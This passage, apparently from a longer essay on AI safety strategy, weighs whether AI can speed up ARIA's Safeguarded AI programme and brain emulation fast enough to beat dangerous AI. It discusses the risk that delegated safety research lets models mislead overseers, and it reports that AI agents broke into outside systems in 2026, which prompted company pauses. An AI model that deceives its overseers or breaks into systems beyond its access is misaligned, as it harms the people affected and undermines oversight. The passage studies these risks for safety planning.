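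Some fixed stages can't move to the start. Researchers can image a brain before good tracing software exists, but they have to write a world model before testing it on patients, and build an emulation before comparing it with a living mouse. A single stage may also take longer than the time available, in which case reordering the work doesn't help. If imaging a mouse brain takes five years, the program can't finish in 3.5, however fast the rest of the work goes, unless someone pays for more microscopes.

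### How Safeguarded AI changed course

AI advanced faster than the planners of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme had expected. In the programme's original 2024 plan, ARIA proposed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and help train a controller that was easy to verify. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

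The demonstration had a political purpose. ARIA hoped to convince scientists worldwide that developers could restrict powerful AI to systems with quantitative guarantees. It wanted to show that doing so could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in under 15 years, and meanwhile yield more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value.

In the plan's simple game-theory model, whether rival powers cooperate depends on how long the research takes. If it takes more than about 25 years, they don't want to cooperate. Between 14 and 25 years, they would all gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by breaking the agreement. Below 14 years, cooperating makes sense for each as long as it expects the others to do the same. The thresholds also depend on how much the safe route earns. ARIA put the perceived research time at 30 years and hoped a successful programme would lower it to 13,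 with 10 as the true figure.

This plan left its slowest stage, reaching consensus, until last. AI could speed up the demonstration, but the consensus was supposed to follow from it. ARIA did explore joint workshops and working groups with other countries in the meantime.

ARIA set aside £18 million of the programme's £59 million for machine learning. It wanted to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit organization with strong security and governance. ARIA (2025) first offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the main grant.

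ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. He said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had concluded that he would probably select no team, because many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would "come online soon by default". He and his colleagues stopped the selection close to the deadline.

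ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems, which was meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through verified products at much less risk than through a general chatbot. ARIA said the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Teams that already had funding could finish their projects. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing what to build. Such interviews are slow human work that a program can start early.

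In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA moved the £18 million to its software tools. It also judged that international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time, and turned to making society more resilient.

| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI | Leading models adapted by one £18 million non-profit | General models from AI companies |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Security-critical software |
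| How it reduces risk | Consensus on deploying powerful AI only with guarantees | Systems that are harder to attack |

The programme got its proof-writing AI sooner and didn't have to pay to develop it, so it could spend the money on languages for modeling more kinds of systems, databases that many agents can use at once, and ways for people to review specifications. Its new projects also move faster. ARIA has been accepting proposals for verified security software since September 2026, and the chosen teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so a project that took years to show results would be of little use.

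In return, ARIA gave up a developer chosen for its security and governance. It now relies on AI companies, and it lists as an open question whether their models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". It also gave up trying, at least for now, to make guarantees a condition of deployment. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The firewall could protect a water system from attackers who use AI, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing an AI system with no guarantee.

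The programme is a single case, and the explanation comes from its own staff. ARIA also lists faster AI and fading consensus as two separate changes, so governments might have failed to agree even if AI had advanced slowly. Still, the outcome fits the race calculation, because AI progress produced much of the technical work early but left less time for the political stage that had to follow.

### Giving safety research to AI

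ARIA now expects general AI models to do much of the work. The philosopher Carlsmith defends this approach more broadly in *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps researchers build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them do safety research, measure risks and hold back development when necessary, which lets them use stronger AI safely. If only the first loop benefits from AI labor, he expects disaster unless the safety problem is easy or people slow development a great deal. In the race example, a safety team without AI would still need 14 years, while the danger would arrive in 3.5 years.

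Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is good enough to improve safety greatly but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He admits that this period may never come or may pass too quickly to use, or that people may fail to get useful safety work out of the models. He also worries that AI will be able to automate capability research well before it can do safety research. In that case, even assuming equal speedups would overstate how much AI helps safety.

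One commenter objected that Carlsmith draws one line for how capable AI is and another for how capable it can safely be, when each developer has its own pair of lines and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The race calculation has the same weakness. The safety program has to finish before the quickest or least careful developer creates the danger, not just before the average developer does.

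#### Work that people can check

Carlsmith's second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge its quality. They judge some work by whether it improves a number, such as a model's error rate. Ordinary science has no single number to improve, but experiments and formal methods can test its ideas. People can judge conceptual research, which includes philosophy and overall safety strategy, only by thinking and arguing, and they often continue to disagree. Carlsmith is most hopeful about giving AI the research that experiments or formal methods can check. He would then use the results to find better ways of judging the rest.

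Machine-checked proofs are in the easiest group for this purpose. Neuron tracing and brain modeling count as ordinary science, but Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists find progress harder because they have limited experimental access to the brain. Defining harm and deciding how faithful an emulation has to be are largely conceptual problems. Carlsmith's approach is therefore more useful for the stages that AI has already made much faster than for those that now delay both programs.

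Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) is more pessimistic. Wentworth compares people who delegate safety research to AI with clients who hire an expert in a field they don't understand. Such clients can't tell a good expert from a confident bad one and may misunderstand the answers.

In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan would work, so trial and error can't fix the problem.

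Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about the problem themselves, since even partial understanding would help them notice mistakes. Better software interfaces would help too, but their designers would need to know which mistakes to guard against.

In a review posted below the essay, a reviewer replies that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who solved the safety problem could never convince anyone else. The reviewer thinks that careful people could get some value from AI research by moving one step at a time, but that they would also need strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

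The reviewer has the better argument about proofs, because a proof checker tests every step, so a team can use a correct proof it doesn't understand. Wentworth's argument is stronger when it comes to specifications. A programmer who doesn't realize that a sorting program must keep every number won't think to ask whether the specification requires it. ARIA recognizes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it funds tools to show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If Wentworth is right, these tools will work best for the kinds of mistakes their designers already know about.

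#### Improving people first

Some people oppose any delegation to AI until humans have made far more progress on safety. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, thought human researchers couldn't make that progress unaided. They wanted to pause AI development until people had become more intelligent, possibly through brain emulation.

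Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation and on using AI to speed it up. Like Salamon, he thinks emulated researchers might have human values from the start, but he expects this route to need a very long pause if AI is advancing quickly. He calls a rush to build emulations with AI "no more comforting" than automating safety research directly.

### Choosing what to speed up

The speedups don't have to be equal. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can make particular uses of AI arrive sooner. Even a small gain could be crucial if it gets a protective tool ready before the danger it guards against arrives. In the race example, a program that starts with its fixed stage needs to work only 12% faster than the AI researchers to catch up with them.

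They suggest several ways to gain that time:

- collect training data and write tests for the task, so that models become good at it sooner
- build software that helps existing models do it
- persuade the people who control computing power to spend some of it on safety
- remove obstacles such as awkward interfaces or a lack of trust

ConnectomeBench2, the large set of proofreading decisions, is a project of the first kind. Another advantage is that a team can start most of these projects without anyone's permission, while slowing down a dangerous technology often requires many parties to agree.

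However, companies may soon build the same tools themselves. The winner of ARIA's cancelled grant, for example, would have spent £18 million developing abilities that ARIA expected general models to have soon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that a safety-minded funder may gain only weeks or months on the most profitable or fashionable uses, but they think it could gain years where there is less money to be made.

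Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests investing in work that AI will automate slowly, such as anything that needs human input or experiments on "biological time-scales". The race calculation supports this, since moving the 2-year fixed stage from the end to the beginning saves 19 months. If the stage stayed last, the safety team's tools would have to be four times as fast from the start to save as much. An emulation program could follow this advice by recording living animals at length before preserving their brains. A provable-safety program could start collecting patient data for its world models, and asking people what risks they will accept, before it has the proof tools to use the answers.

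### When safety work helps AI companies

Tools for safety research can also speed up AI development in general. Forethought's appendices treat this as a downside to weigh against the benefit of having the tool sooner. Something like negotiation software would probably have a tiny effect on the rest of AI, but proof tools are much more central to AI research and so could have a larger one.

ARIA plans to release its tools openly and expects AI companies to train their next models on them. A model can attempt a proof and receive a reward if the checker accepts it. The checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs make the tools more useful.

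He doesn't mention in the interview that a model that learns to write verified code may also get better at ordinary programming and reasoning, which make up much of AI research. ARIA doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but the race example shows how to weigh it. Suppose a new proof tool doubles the safety team's speed and makes capability work 10% faster. If the fixed stage comes last, the program finishes about ten months sooner, after 4.4 years, and dangerous AI arrives about six weeks sooner, after 3.4 years. The program narrows the gap but still loses the race. If the fixed stage comes first, the program wins by about four months.

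By this measure, proof tools look worth building even if they help AI companies somewhat. That would change if proofs were a small part of the program, because the safety side would then save little time while AI companies would still get the full benefit.

The concern with brain emulation, raised in the Effective Altruism Forum post, is that partial results may help AI companies long before an emulation exists. Sandberg and Bostrom presented this as an advantage. In a passage of their roadmap quoted in the blog post *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), they list AI among the applications of "neuromorphic engineering based on partial results", or building machines that borrow some of the brain's methods. Someone who works out how one brain circuit learns could use the same learning rule in an artificial network without understanding the rest of the brain.

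A brain-emulation program delivers its safety benefits only at the end, and a map of a fly's brain or a piece of mouse cortex provides none of them. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. She explains that developers could use what psychologists know about people to choose whom to emulate and what incentives to give them. Fast, copied emulations could also help monitor later, less humanlike AI systems.

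Little evidence so far suggests that brain maps have sped up the development of leading AI models. AI has helped brain research more, since brain mappers and modelers depend on the AI industry's chips and learning methods. This could change if models of learning in real brain circuits improve, and ideas from them would pass easily to AI developers because Google does both kinds of research.

### What a pause would gain

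A pause in capability work helps even with stages that faster tools can't shorten, such as trials and negotiations, because each month of pause gives them another month, however long they take.

Carlsmith suggests that if people can manage only limited restraint, they may do best to save it for the sweet spot, when AI can do the most safety work. To quantify this with the race example, suppose all capability work pauses and the tools stop improving, but the safety team keeps using the tools it has. The fixed stage comes last, as in the original example.

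| Start of the pause | Speedup from AI at that time | Pause needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | None | 9.3 years |
| After 1 year | 2 times | 4.7 years |
| After 2 years | 4 times | 2.4 years |
| After 3 years | 8 times | 1.7 years |

A later pause can be much shorter but is also much riskier. The pause in the last row begins only six months before the danger would have arrived. If the dangerous system needed 10 years of work instead of 15, it would arrive just before the pause began. Carlsmith himself also objects that early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practice and working institutions. He adds that people have good reason to doubt developers who race ahead while promising to stop at the last moment.

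AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but did not set a date.

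The shortest pause in the table is about 45 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. The company pauses were also partial, and other developers could keep working during them. But they are weak evidence about how long a pause could last, because the companies paused to fix particular security problems rather than to give a safety program years to finish, and no government or treaty required them to stop. The pauses do show that a company can halt valuable training at short notice when it sees a clear enough reason.

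The table assumes that the safety team keeps its AI during a pause, but OpenAI's September pause suggests it might not. That pause covered the training and evaluation of the most capable models and also their use of tools, which agents need to write proofs. If the team lost its AI, the last part of the work in the final row would take 1.9 years instead of three months, and the pause would have to last 3.4 years instead of 1.7.
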